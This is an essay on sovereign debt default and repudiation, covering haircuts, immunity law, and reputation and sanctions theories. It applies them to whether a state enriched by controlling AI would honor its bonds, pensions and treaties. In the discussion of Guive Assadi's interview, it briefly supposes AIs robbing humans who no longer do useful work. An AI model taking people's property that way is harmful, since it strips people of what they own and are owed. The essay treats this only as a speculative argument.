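# Sovereign debt repudiation and what it predicts for claims on states that control AI

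## Claims on states and the ways states avoid paying them

Sovereign debt is money that a state owes to bondholders, banks or other governments. States have borrowed abroad for more than two hundred years, and many have failed to repay, some because they ran out of money and others because their governments could have paid but chose not to. These refusals bear on whether a state that became far richer and stronger through artificial intelligence (AI) would keep its earlier promises. A state controls AI if its government owns, commands or can commandeer the most capable AI systems. Such a state would still have its old bonds, pensions and treaties to honor, and perhaps newer promises to share the gains from AI. No state has yet been in this position, so the evidence has to come from older refusals.

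A claim on a state is a right to payment from it under a bond, loan, statute or treaty. A bondholder, a retired worker and an allied government can all hold one. When a state stops paying, its creditors have fewer remedies than a company's creditors do. An unpaid creditor of a company can sue, and a court can order the seizure of the company's property. If the property won't cover all the debts, a bankruptcy court divides it up. States have no bankruptcy court. Ehmke (2015), in *A Market Approach to Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, calls a collective procedure of that kind the missing keystone of international sovereign finance. Lenders to companies can also demand collateral, which is property they may take if the loan goes bad, but Kim, in *Inequality and Sovereign Default under Democracy*, points out that strict means of enforcement against a state are typically unavailable.

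A state can also change its domestic law to excuse its own default, or so that the event no longer counts as one. Ams, Baqir and colleagues, in *Sovereign Default*, treat this power as inherent in sovereignty, limited only by the constitution and the domestic courts that enforce it. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, think economists have given it too little weight. The standard models treat a state as a defective company, a borrower that cannot bind itself because nobody can enforce the contract. Gelpern and Panizza would start instead from the state's authority to charter companies, regulate banks, make the rules of its own debt market and bargain with other states over access to theirs. This change in approach matters for a state that has suddenly grown powerful, because new wealth adds to its authority but not to its formal immunity from lawsuits, which is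 the same for rich and poor states.

### Six ways of paying less

A government has several ways to pay less than it promised, which differ in what the government admits and whether the creditor has grounds to sue.

| Way | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Fails to pay a debt on the terms it promised | In 1982 Mexico announced a moratorium, a unilateral stop on payments. |
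| Restructuring | Swaps old debt for new debt, usually on worse terms for the creditor | In March 2012 Greek bondholders took deep losses in an exchange, though Greece had missed no payment. |
| Repudiation | Declares that it does not owe the debt | Russia's revolutionary government rejected the old regime's debts. |
| Abrogation | Cancels one term of a contract by law | In 1933 the United States cancelled the promise of payment in gold. |
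| Inflation | Pays the promised sum in money that buys less | A bond repays 100 after prices have doubled, and the 100 buys what 50 used to buy. |
| Amendment of a statute | Rewrites the law that created the claim | A parliament raises the age at which a state pension begins. |

Mexico's moratorium and Russia's repudiation both stopped payment, but Mexico did not dispute that it owed the money. Governments rarely do. Ams and colleagues observe that repudiation does all the harm of an ordinary default, and that most cases have followed a change of regime. Creditors can still recover something after a government declares a debt invalid. In 2008 Ecuador claimed that two bonds from an earlier government were illegitimate and pledged not to pay them. The following year it offered to buy them back, more than 90 percent of the creditors took part, and Ecuador shed nearly two thirds of the debt.

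The Greek debt exchange shows why default is hard to define. Lawyers look for a breach of contract, and there was none, because the exchange changed the contracts and creditors took the loss under the new terms. Economists look at what creditors received. To accommodate both views, Ams and colleagues divide defaults into three types. A technical default is a breach that markets regard as minor, such as late paperwork. A contractual default is a breach that outside judges such as rating agencies also count as default, such as a payment more than thirty days late. A substantive default is a loss that those judges would count as default although nobody breached the contract, as in the Greek exchange.

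Inflation usually falls outside all these categories. Rating agencies do not normally count it as default, because they reason that a state that prints its own money can always produce the sum it owes. They do count a forced conversion of the debt into another currency. A state can also use taxation to reduce what its creditors receive. In 1999 Turkey imposed a retroactive withholding tax of 4 to 19 percent on the interest from its domestic-currency bonds, taking back part of the interest it paid.

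Ams and colleagues discuss three interruptions in payment on US Treasury securities, in 1814, 1933 and 1979, the last caused by administrative delays. They doubt whether an event without discernible legal or economic consequences should count as a default, which seems to concede too much. Excluding such events may suit a rating agency, but it is a poor rule for anyone who wants to know why states pay, because it would leave out the very cases in which a state broke its word and suffered nothing for it.

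### Whose law, and which creditor

How many of these methods a debtor state can use depends on the law that governs the bond. Its legislature can change the terms of debt issued under the state's own law, but not the terms of bonds governed by English or New York law. Those bonds usually list "events of default", such as a payment still unpaid after a grace period of ten to thirty days, a repudiation or a false statement to lenders. After such an event, creditors may demand the whole principal at once, though in many bonds the holders of at least 25 percent of the principal must first vote to do so.

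Most of the world's sovereign debt is governed by the borrowing state's own law, and its contracts specify very little about what happens if the state does not pay. The federal regulation that sets the terms for most tradable US Treasury securities has 34 sections, of which 30 concern auction procedure, one concerns the time of payment, and none deals with default or changes to the terms. Rich states borrow on such contracts from residents and foreigners alike, as Gelpern and Panizza note, so a European pension fund that holds a Treasury bond depends on American law and American courts. A state can use inflation to reduce the real value of debt in its own currency, whichever law governs that debt, but it cannot do this to debt in another state's currency.

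Private creditors can sue a state that does not pay, while governments that lend to other governments normally settle disputes through diplomacy. Ams and colleagues report research by Schlegl and co-authors finding that states fall behind on debts to other governments more readily than on debts to private creditors, and often obtain larger reductions on them. Many observers had assumed the opposite. Rating agencies generally do not record a missed payment to another government as a default. Multilateral lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are the exception, since states are least likely to default on them. Being a government therefore gives an ally little assurance that a powerful state will honor its claim.

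### Sovereign immunity

Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing a state or seizing its assets without its consent or a legal exception. In the United States, *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2011), the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, makes foreign states immune from American courts unless an exception applies. Two exceptions matter most to creditors. The first applies when the state has waived its immunity, and the state cannot later withdraw the waiver unless the waiver's own terms allow it. The second applies when the lawsuit concerns a commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States, which includes an act abroad that has a "direct effect" there. Courts must decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature, not its purpose.

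In 1992, in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover*, the U.S. Supreme Court largely settled that government borrowing is commercial, even though states borrow for reasons that no company has. Argentina had issued dollar bonds, the Bonods, as part of a plan to stabilise its currency. When they began to mature in May 1986, the government concluded that it lacked the foreign exchange to redeem them, extended the time for payment by presidential decree, and offered substitutes. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which together held $1.3 million of the bonds, refused the offer and demanded payment in New York. Argentina argued that the bonds were part of a public programme for managing a shortage of foreign exchange. The Court unanimously held that the reason for issuing them was irrelevant. A government acts commercially when it acts "in the manner of a private player" in a market and not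 as the market's regulator, and private parties issue bonds all the time. The Court also found that the rescheduling had a direct effect in the United States, because money due at a New York bank had not arrived.

The same distinction between player and regulator probably excludes a large class of claims. A state that cuts a statutory pension is legislating, which no private party can do, so a pensioner abroad would have trouble suing under this exception. The Act also covers only foreign states. A citizen can sue her own government at home only to the extent that it has consented to be sued.

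Winning a lawsuit against a state is also easier than collecting the money. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, a creditor with a judgment can generally reach a foreign state's property only if it is in the United States, the state uses it for commercial activity there, and a further condition holds, such as a waiver or a link between the property and the claim. The U.S. Code's *Certain types of property immune from execution* protects military property, as well as property that a foreign central bank holds for its own account, unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived the central bank's protection. A state's largest and most liquid holdings are often of these kinds.

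Because creditors have so few remedies, much writing on sovereign debt gives law a marginal role. But in *The Relevance of Law to Sovereign Debt*, Weidemaier and Gulati (2015) argue that although debts may be hard to enforce, legal rules still shape the market, beginning with which borrowers count as sovereign. In *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer likewise saw several high-profile lawsuits as a sign that courts might again help to enforce sovereign debt contracts.

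### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of what creditors lose is the haircut, the share of a claim's value that disappears in a settlement. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, compute it as

H = 1 − (present value of the new debt ÷ present value of the old debt)

Present value is what a stream of future payments is worth today, discounted for the wait and the risk. If a creditor swaps an old bond worth 100 for a new one worth 55, the haircut is 1 − 55/100, or 45 percent, which is close to the average in their data since 1815.

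The formula uses present value because a state can impose a heavy loss without reducing the face value, the principal that it promises to repay. Suppose a state owes 100 today and replaces the debt with a promise to pay 100 in ten years, without interest. At a discount rate of 6 percent the new promise is worth about 56, so the haircut is 44 percent. At a rate of 3 percent the haircut would be about 26 percent, and at 10 percent about 61 percent. Graf von Luckner and colleagues discount both the old and the new debt at the market yield at the time of the restructuring. H is then the creditor's loss relative to a small holdout, a creditor who rejects the settlement, if that holdout were later paid in full. About half of the restructurings in their data delayed the payments without reducing the face value.

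When one crisis leads to several debt exchanges, the losses compound. Two 30 percent haircuts on the whole debt leave the creditor with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original value, a cumulative loss of 51 percent. The data cover only foreign private creditors, so they exclude losses to other governments and to citizens, such as pension cuts passed by a parliament.

### Cannot pay and will not pay

A haircut measures creditors' losses but does not explain them. When a company cannot pay, a court can inspect its balance sheet. But what a state can pay depends partly on how much it is willing to tax its own people, and creditors cannot see that limit. Kahan and Leshem (2021) base their analysis of sovereign bond contracts on the borrower knowing more than its lenders about its ability to pay. A government has good reason to claim it cannot pay, and sometimes the claim is true.

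One response is that the distinction hardly exists. Kim quotes the economists Bulow and Rogoff, who wrote in 1989 that states could clearly repay most such debts over a long horizon if they had the political will. Taken strictly, that makes nearly every default a refusal, even when paying would have meant closing hospitals, so the category no longer helps to tell defaults apart.

Under a narrower test, a case counts as a refusal when able to pay only if the state had the means, and the finding is much firmer if it paid others at the same time. "Means" covers cash, reserves in the right currency, and money that the government could have raised through ordinary taxes or borrowing. Payment to others proves little alone, because a state that has 60 and owes 100 cannot pay everyone in full. It does show that some money was available and which creditors the government thought it most risky to offend.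 Ams and colleagues cite Kaletsky's 1985 finding that nearly all debtors kept paying their trade debts while they defaulted on bank loans, presumably because a halt in trade credit would have hurt them more. Later work has found defaults on trade creditors to be more common than that. By its own account, Argentina did not have the foreign exchange in 1986, so on that account its rescheduling was a default but not a refusal when able to pay.

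A state that AI has made far richer could afford to pay the claims on it. Ordinary defaults are therefore a limited guide to how it would behave, because governments are more likely to default in recessions, and the record consists mostly of states under strain. The closer precedents are the states that Buiter and Rahbari (2013) examine in *Why do governments default, and why don't they default more often?*, which are rich enough for default to be a matter of "won't pay". They argue that sovereign debt contracts rely almost entirely on self-enforcement, meaning that a debtor keeps its promise only while it finds paying better than refusing.

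Economists have two rival explanations for why states are better off repaying. One is that states repay so they can borrow again (the reputation theory), and the other is that they repay because creditors or creditors' governments can punish them if they refuse (the sanctions theory).

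## The view that states pay to keep their credit

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, show how the wish to borrow again can make a state repay. They start with a country whose income rises and falls, such as a farming country with occasional crop failures. It borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it refuses to repay, lenders stop lending, and it has to get through the next crop failure on whatever it has stored. So when a payment falls due in a good year, the government pays as long as being able to borrow in later bad years is worth more to it than the money it could keep.

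Suppose that the payment is 10 and that access to credit is worth 1 a year. Governments, like people, care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a benefit next year counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now, a benefit in two years for 0.95² of it, and so on. Permanent access is then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19

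Suppose default would save a government 10 but end its access to credit, which is worth 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, the lost access adds up to 19, so the government pays. If access is worth only 0.4 a year, the total is 7.6 and the government defaults. It pays only if access is worth more than about 0.53 a year. A less patient government needs a larger benefit from access to keep paying. At a discount factor of 0.9, perhaps because the government expects to lose the next election, access worth 1 a year adds up to only 9, and the government defaults.

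Lenders can make the same calculation, so in the first example they would let the government owe at most 19. Eaton and Gersovitz call this limit a credit ceiling, and in their simplest case it rises with the variability of the country's income. A country with unstable income can therefore be a safer borrower than a stable one, because it will need to borrow again. If income follows a predictable cycle, defaults never happen, though the threat of default still limits what the country can borrow. If bad years come at random, some defaults do happen, mostly when income is low, and instability may lower the ceiling instead. Charging a defaulter more for its next loan does not deter default on its own, since "the higher interest, not being paid, is irrelevant."

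This account assumes that lenders never lend again to a state that defaults, and that the state has no good substitute for their loans. Both assumptions are in doubt.

### How long lenders stay away

In the example, a seven-year ban on borrowing would cost the government only about 5.7, so it would default. The ban would have to last 15 years to cost it more than the 10.

For a long time the evidence suggested that real bans were far shorter than that. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, summarise thirty years of research in which defaulters often regained access to credit within two years and did not pay much more for it. They thought the earlier studies had measured the wrong thing, because they recorded only whether a state had defaulted and so treated a brief lapse the same as a loss of most of the debt. Cruces and Trebesch instead estimated the haircut (the share of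 value that creditors lost) in 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, and tracked each state's borrowing costs afterwards. A haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with bond spreads (the extra yield that investors demand over a safe bond) 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. It was also associated with a 50 percent lower likelihood of returning to the market in any given year.

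Lenders do seem to remember, but it is less clear whether they punish enough to deter default. On a debt of 100, the larger haircut saves the state about 22. If the state then borrowed 100 and paid the extra 1.5 percent for seven years, that would cost it 10.5, and the measured penalty shrinks well before then. Higher interest alone would not have made repayment worthwhile, so most of the deterrence would have to come from losing access to credit. The figures are also correlations. Governments that impose larger haircuts are often in deeper trouble, and investors may be avoiding the trouble rather than punishing the haircut.

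Historical accounts, including Michael Tomz's (2007), had helped establish market exclusion as a main penalty for default, and estimates based on countries' total borrowing put its typical length at three to seven years. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, found that this long exclusion was largely a measurement error. If a country borrows $5 million from one bank in a year when it repays $8 million to others, its net borrowing is negative, so it looks shut out even though it is getting new credit. They used confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds, which identify individual lenders, to follow 120 emerging and developing economies from 1970 to 2020. About two thirds of defaulters borrowed again from a private foreign lender within a year, well before they had settled with their old creditors. The median time without new credit was nine months.

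A state that defaults still loses credit. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that more than half of a defaulter's private foreign creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 percent on average. The drop was largest in the fourth year, at about 90 percent, and full recovery took more than a decade. The lenders who remained were disproportionately specialists in troubled states, and bond investors stayed away for long periods. In their model, a state regains its reputation by borrowing from these specialists and repaying them, and other lenders gradually return as they see it repay.

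This penalty is milder than the one Eaton and Gersovitz had in mind. As a very rough estimate, a defaulter that loses half the value of its access for ten years loses about 3.8 in the example, too little to make it pay 10. Graf von Luckner and Horn similarly find, using a standard model of sovereign default, that exclusion as short as they measured cannot sustain the debts that states actually carry. Deterrence then has to come from the slow loss of lenders, and its strength depends on how badly a state needs a wide choice of them. All the borrowers Graf von Luckner and Horn studied were poor or middle-income countries. Rich states may face a smaller penalty, and US borrowing costs after the abrogation of 1933 could help test this.

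### A state that saves no longer needs lenders

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, raised a more basic objection to the other assumption, that a defaulter has no substitute for loans. They argued that a state could default, put the money it owed into savings abroad, and use those savings instead of loans. The economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe gave a short proof for a simple case in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*. Here is their proof with made-up numbers.

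Suppose a government has a project every second year that costs 100 and returns 150 a year later, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the government always repays, it borrows 100, pays back 105 and has 45 to spend each time. If it instead defaults once and keeps the whole 150, it can deposit 95.24 in a foreign bank and spend 54.76. A year later the deposit has grown to 100, which pays for the next project. The government can repeat this forever, with 54.76 to spend each time instead of 45. Losing its lenders does it no harm, because it can finance the project itself.

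The general proof works the same way. Any sequence of loans and repayments has a date when the present value of the debt is at its highest, and from then on the government pays back more than it receives. It would do better to default on that date and invest the payments it would have made. Lenders can foresee this, so they never lend. Irregular incomes don't rescue the theory either, because a state that can save abroad may also be able to buy contracts there that pay out when its harvest fails. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries must rest on direct sanctions, although *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, which presents their bargaining model, acknowledges that the reputation explanation probably has some validity too.

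The view that states pay to keep their credit depends heavily on whether a defaulter's savings abroad are safe. Eaton and Gersovitz expected creditors to seize such savings, leaving the state with gold or with projects at home such as irrigation dams, and they noted that banks had impounded Iranian balances in late 1979. However, central banks' own holdings in the United States are now immune from seizure by creditors, so a careful defaulter has somewhere to keep its money. Bulow and Rogoff's result is for small countries, but a state that controls AI could have a very large economy, and it might then have more to save than the rest of the world could safely absorb. It could still invest at home, in power plants and data centers, and that would do almost as well as saving abroad.

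### Replies to the savings objection

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, treat lending between states as barter over time, in which each side gives in some years and receives in others. No outside authority enforces any loan in their model, including a deposit abroad, which is itself a loan. Bulow and Rogoff's proof therefore breaks down, because it relies on foreign bankers who always honor their contracts with depositors. Each side keeps to the arrangement because it expects to gain from continuing it, and the only punishment is a change in future payments. Lending survives in their model, but only while the borrower still has something to gain from it.

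Cole and Kehoe accept Bulow and Rogoff's proof but deny that it settles the matter. In *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe 1997), a government is either honest, meaning that it suffers greatly from breaking any contract, or normal, meaning that it breaks a contract whenever it gains by doing so. Outsiders cannot tell which it is, so they judge it by what it does. A government that cheats its bankers reveals that it is not honest to everyone else who has to trust it, including the foreign company about to drill an oil well, the citizen about to open a tortilla shop, and the ally in a defense pact.

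Their example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited foreign debt payments to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, even though the money saved on debt should have reduced the government's need to seize other assets. Investors turned out to be right to move their money, because García proposed to nationalise the banks and insurance companies in 1987. But he had broken two kinds of contract at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the capital flight was due to the limit on debt payments.

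Another relationship helps make a government pay only if it brings large benefits that do not run out. Adding a second group of bankers doesn't change the decision, because it doubles both the gain and the loss from default. In the earlier example, access to credit worth 0.4 a year was not enough to make the government pay. If default would also drive away investors whose presence is worth 0.5 a year, the total loss from default rises to 0.9 × 19 = 17.1, and the government pays the 10.

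This seems to be the best form of the reputation theory, but it depends on outsiders drawing broad conclusions from a single default, which they don't always do. An investor who thinks a government cheats only foreign banks has no reason to leave. Kaletsky describes debtors that defaulted on banks but not on trade credit, which suggests that a government can break its promises to one group and keep the confidence of another.

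### What fast growth does to old debts

For a state enriched by AI, the hopeful argument is that its old promises will have become too cheap to be worth breaking. Suppose that a state owes 100 percent of its annual output and borrows only to cover the interest. If the interest rate is 3 percent and output grows by 15 percent a year, its debt after ten years is

100 × (1.03 ÷ 1.15)¹⁰ ≈ 33 percent of output

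The debt burden has fallen by two thirds, although the state has repaid nothing. If the interest rate rises to 13 percent, the same calculation gives a burden of about 84 percent of output, and the interest alone then costs nearly 11 percent of output a year.

Interest rates might well rise along with growth. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulating capital pushed interest rates down in the past, because machines are worth less when there are too few workers to use them. Once machines can do all the work, each new one stays useful and that downward pressure may disappear. A government would then have to compete for savings with highly productive robot factories. It could probably still borrow at a lower rate than a factory owner, since its bonds are safer, but a 3 percent interest rate looks too low then.

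Fixed-rate bonds keep their original rate until they mature, so a state with long-term debt would end up nearer to 33 percent and a state that must keep refinancing nearer to 84 percent. The fixed rate hurts creditors, because a ten-year bond that pays 3 percent is worth only about 46 percent of its face value when investors can get 13 percent elsewhere. Creditors bear this loss even if the state never misses a payment.

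Growth makes a debt easier to pay, but it can also remove the reason to pay it. After ten years of 15 percent growth, a payment of 10 that once came out of an output of 100 comes out of an output of about 405. If the value of credit has grown in proportion, it is about 4 a year, or 77 in total, and the state readily pays. But Eaton and Gersovitz warn that rapidly growing countries may have less incentive to repay, because they do not expect to return to the market. Such a country borrows most before the boom, against its future income. A state that borrowed to build data centers and then took in more revenue than it could spend would fit this description closely, and lenders who saw this early would hesitate to fund the building. Still, the state would need lenders for as long as it kept building, and even a weak reason to pay may be enough when the payment is small relative to income.

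### Would AIs protect the property of others?

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, offers a reason to respect property that does not depend on borrowing. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he proposes that AIs with stable goals should have the right to earn wages, own things and make contracts. They would come to rely on the property system and would not want to damage it by robbing humans, even if humans no longer did any useful work. He compares this to the other 49 American states, which have the votes to change the Constitution and seize the property of Alaskans, worth about a trillion dollars by his estimate. He thinks they hold back because everyone else would realise that their own property might be next, and would have less reason to work or invest.

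Filan objected that Alaskans work and could put up a fight, whereas AIs could easily single out humans who produce nothing and cut off only them. Assadi answered that each generation of AIs will expect a better one to replace it, so it too has reason to fear a rule that lets the productive rob the obsolete. AIs that never expected to become obsolete might still trade with others that did, and those others could strike or demand higher wages. This is a decent answer as long as AI keeps improving and no single group of AIs can manage without the rest.

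The argument is about AIs that own property. A government writes the property rules, and it can pass a law that takes from one group and leaves the others alone. For the argument to apply to a state, some group that the government depends on would have to think it could be treated like the unpaid creditors. Alaskans have that protection because they are fellow citizens. Foreign bondholders mostly do not, and a government that refuses to pay them can credibly tell its own people that they are not next. Cole and Kehoe's reply has the same weakness.

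The frightened group would also need to be able to hurt the government by withholding work, money or votes, as workers and taxpayers usually have been. AIs that do the work under the government's command and own nothing would have no property to fear for and would not strike on anyone's behalf. Elections could create some of the missing fear, since a party that expects to lose office has reason to keep rules that protect the losers, much as Assadi's AIs have reason to protect the obsolete. That reason would weaken if control of AI made the party confident of staying in power.

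## The view that states pay only those who can make refusal costly

On the sanctions theory, a government has little reason to pay anyone who cannot hurt it. Its defenders doubt that a promise alone is enough, though they do not claim that governments are unusually dishonest, so they ask what a creditor could do if payments stopped. Bulow and Rogoff, whose savings argument badly damaged the reputation theory, worked out the standard answer in 1989.

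### Bargaining under threat

In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the creditors' weapon is trade. Creditors can go to their own courts to seize a defaulter's shipments and bank accounts, and banks can withhold the short-term credit that finances goods in transit. The country can still trade, but only by roundabout routes and at a loss. (Bulow and Rogoff presumed that invading a country to collect its debts was a thing of the past.)

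When creditors seize a cargo, the country loses all of it, but the creditors recover only part because legal costs take up the rest. Both sides do better with a settlement, and its size depends on how they divide what they save by avoiding seizure.

Suppose a country owes 10 this year. Its exports are worth 6 abroad and nothing at home, and its creditors can stop all of them, so sanctions would cost it 6. The two sides take turns proposing a payment in return for letting the goods through, and the goods spoil a little with each rejected offer. If delay hurts both sides equally, they settle at once on an even split, so the country pays 3 and keeps 3. The creditors can't collect the other 7 because they have no further sanctions to threaten. The country would still pay 3 if it owed 8 or 100.

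The even split holds only when the threat is large. In general the payment is the smallest of three amounts: the creditors' share in an unrestricted bargain, the country's gain from selling its goods abroad instead of using them at home, and the damage creditors can do to its trade.

| Exports worth 6 abroad | Bargained share | Gain from trade | Possible damage | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods useless at home, creditors can stop them all | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
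| Goods worth 5 at home, creditors can stop them all | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Goods useless at home, creditors can do damage of 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Goods useless at home, creditors can do no damage | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If creditors can do only 2 in damage, they collect 2. The country could refuse to pay, ship its goods anyway and keep 4, which is more than the 3 it would get from an even split, so the creditors have to leave it 4. Once the possible damage exceeds 3, a harsher penalty brings them nothing extra. They get nothing at all if seizing the goods would cost them more than it brought in, because the country would know they were bluffing.

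The split also depends on how patient each side is. If the goods do not spoil, the creditors' share is d ÷ (d + r), where d is the rate at which the debtor's leaders discount the future and r is the world interest rate. With d at 10 percent and r at 5 percent, the creditors get two thirds, or 4 out of 6. If r rises to 8 percent, they get about 3.3, because they are more eager to recover their money and invest it elsewhere. An AI boom that raised interest rates could therefore weaken old creditors' bargaining position as well as reduce the market value of their bonds.

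Bulow and Rogoff's evidence is mostly estimates of what sanctions would cost. Peruvian officials thought that getting round them would cost 10 to 15 percent of the value of Peru's trade. For Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, a loss of about 9 percent would have cost more than paying 5 percent of their foreign debt each year. Jesús Silva Herzog, Mexico's finance minister, said that refusing to pay made no sense for a country that imported 30 percent of its food. Bulow and Rogoff also cite Kennecott, an American copper company whose Chilean mines the government nationalised. Kennecott had courts seize exported Chilean copper and obtained generous compensation.

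This view is hard to test because a threat that works is never carried out. Few countries have had to smuggle their trade past creditors, as the model predicts, but the same would be true if sanctions were weak and governments paid for some other reason. To support the theory, we need cases in which payments changed when the creditors' power did.

### Creditors with a seat in government

Domestic creditors have other ways to make refusal costly. They may vote, sit in the legislature or run the treasury, so a government that stops paying them puts its own position at risk. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, studied 31 European states and cities between 1250 and 1750. Self-governing cities in the Low Countries and Italy were borrowing long-term in the thirteenth century. Monarchs could not do so until the sixteenth century, and their short-term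 loans were expensive. Edward III of England paid the Bardi, a family of Italian bankers, an effective rate of about 26 percent between 1328 and 1332. Over the whole period, cities could borrow long-term at about two percentage points less than larger states. At a rate of 5 percent, a promise to pay 5 a year forever raises 100, but at 7 percent it raises only 71.

Stasavage's explanation is that the merchants who lent to a city also dominated its council, so they could make sure it raised taxes to repay them. These taxes were mainly on everyday goods, so they fell mostly on poorer citizens. A parliament helped creditors only if they had influence in it, and in larger states the merchants shared parliament with landowners, who seldom lent to the government and did not want to pay taxes to repay those who did. Stasavage reports in *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit* that larger states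 with active parliaments had, on average, no better access to credit than those with weak parliaments or none.

Cities differed from kingdoms in many ways, and hardly any kingdom had an assembly that met often and controlled spending, so comparing the two proves little by itself. Cities where power changed hands provide better evidence. In *Small States, Big Credit?* (Novak and Slauter 2012), Stasavage says that when craft guilds and other taxpayers overthrew the merchants, a city found it harder to borrow even though its economy was the same. Revolts probably frighten lenders whoever wins, so the turmoil may explain some of that effect.

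Creditors do not need a majority in parliament to be repaid. In eighteenth-century Britain, merchants were a small minority in Parliament, but they belonged to the Whig party, which united them with landowners and supported the public debt. By the middle of the century Britain was borrowing at as little as 3 percent. Stasavage also argues that in the nineteenth century parliamentary control made states more creditworthy only while few people had the vote. Extending the vote brought in people who paid taxes but owned no bonds. It presumably made pensions more secure, since most voters expect to draw one.

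Roos (2016), in *Why Not Default?*, examines this power in the debt crises of Mexico in the 1980s, Argentina around 2001 and Greece after 2010. He finds that lenders enforced repayment mainly by threatening to withhold the short-term credit that a heavily indebted state needs to keep running, and that reputation and formal sanctions explain little. The threat was effective when a few large lenders could act together, when creditor states and the IMF supplied emergency loans on strict conditions, and when local bankers with influence over financial policy wanted the government to pay. All three conditions weakened in Argentina, which had borrowed from scattered bondholders, while the IMF and local bankers lost influence over the government. An LSE review (2019) of Roos's later book quotes his conclusion that default is now possible only "when all three enforcement mechanisms have broken down".

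Three cases can show how the pressure worked but not how often it decides the outcome. All three were also poorer or weaker states that urgently needed credit, so they are a poor guide to a state with plenty of revenue. But Roos adds to Bulow and Rogoff's account, which treats the debtor as a single actor facing foreign banks, by showing that in his cases some of the pressure to pay came from people inside the debtor country.

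### How resale can protect foreigners

A foreign creditor without such influence may still get paid by selling the debt to someone with influence. Broner, Martin and Ventura, in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, consider a government that faces no penalty for default and cares only about its own residents.

Suppose a foreigner holds a bond that promises 100, and everyone knows that the government will pay residents but not foreigners. The foreigner would accept any price above zero. A resident who bought the bond for 60 would make 40, so another offers 70, and competition pushes the price up to 100. Residents as a group would be richer if none of them bought, because the 100 would stay in the country, but each gains by buying. When payment is due, residents hold all the bonds. Default would just move money from some residents to others, so the government pays. The foreigner has already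 received the full 100 without threatening anyone.

Selling bonds to residents protects foreign creditors only if the residents believe that the government will pay them. Broner and colleagues expect that a government that wants to default will interfere with these sales through capital controls, which restrict payments across the border, or discourage buyers by threatening not to pay anyone. A government could also pay only those residents who owned their bonds before the trouble began, if it could trace past ownership. That has usually been hard, but it might be much easier for a state with advanced AI.

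Resale also doesn't protect claims that nobody can sell. A pension belongs to one person and a treaty payment to one government, and a promised share of the gains from AI might well take the same form. If foreign bondholders get paid mainly because they can resell their bonds, that gives foreign pensioners and allies no reason to expect payment.

### Weak creditors who got their money

The main objection to the sanctions theory is that states pay many creditors who seem unable to hurt them. A European pension fund that holds US Treasury bonds receives its interest on time, though its contract gives it few remedies and it cannot disrupt American trade. According to Roos, debtors commonly stopped payments unilaterally between the 1820s and the 1930s, but this has since become very rare, even though creditors no longer use force. If debtors had paid because of force, its disappearance should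 have made refusal more common.

Defenders of the theory have answers. Resale could explain the pension fund, since Americans hold the same bonds. Roos argues that the growth of global finance gave lenders a new source of power. Bulow and Rogoff point to the British and American laws of the 1970s that made it easier to sue foreign states. They also argue that if the creditors' home governments care enough about trade with the debtor, the banks and the debtor can hold out until those governments' taxpayers contribute to a settlement. A bank may then get its money even if the debtor doesn't fear it.

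Each of these may be right, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because someone can nearly always find a hidden power to explain why a creditor was paid. The theory also has trouble with the finding that states fall behind more readily on debts to other governments than on debts to private lenders, since governments are the creditors with tariffs and armies. Perhaps governments seldom use these against a debtor because they have so many other interests there. A fair test needs creditors who plainly could not sue, sell, vote or call on a powerful government, and a debtor that knew it.

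### A state with nobody to fear

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this view of power to its extreme in *Dos Capital*, his reply to an essay by Trammell and Patel. Trammell and Patel argue that once robots can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the robots' owners, and the heirs of early investors may end up owning galaxies. Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from their assumptions, but objects to their unstated assumption that whoever holds power will go on respecting property rights without limit.

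Mowshowitz argues that people have bargaining power because governments now need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AIs do all of this, voters can no longer punish a government that ignores them, and he doubts that they would control it for long. People without capital would then live on whatever others chose to give them, because "once those people have no leverage it is charity." Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of states that live on oil revenue and neglect their people. A government that earns its money from AI has less reason to spend on the schools and hospitals that make citizens productive.

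Bulow and Rogoff's model leads to the same conclusion. When the country's goods were worth 5 at home, it paid 1 because it had little to gain from trade. If they were worth 6 at home, it would gain nothing from trade and pay nothing. A state whose AIs could make nearly everything it used to import would be close to that point.

Such a state might still pay some people. Mowshowitz expects most groups in control to share some of the wealth, since a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable. A state that growth had made very rich might honor its old bonds for the same reason, but the bondholders would be relying on its goodwill.

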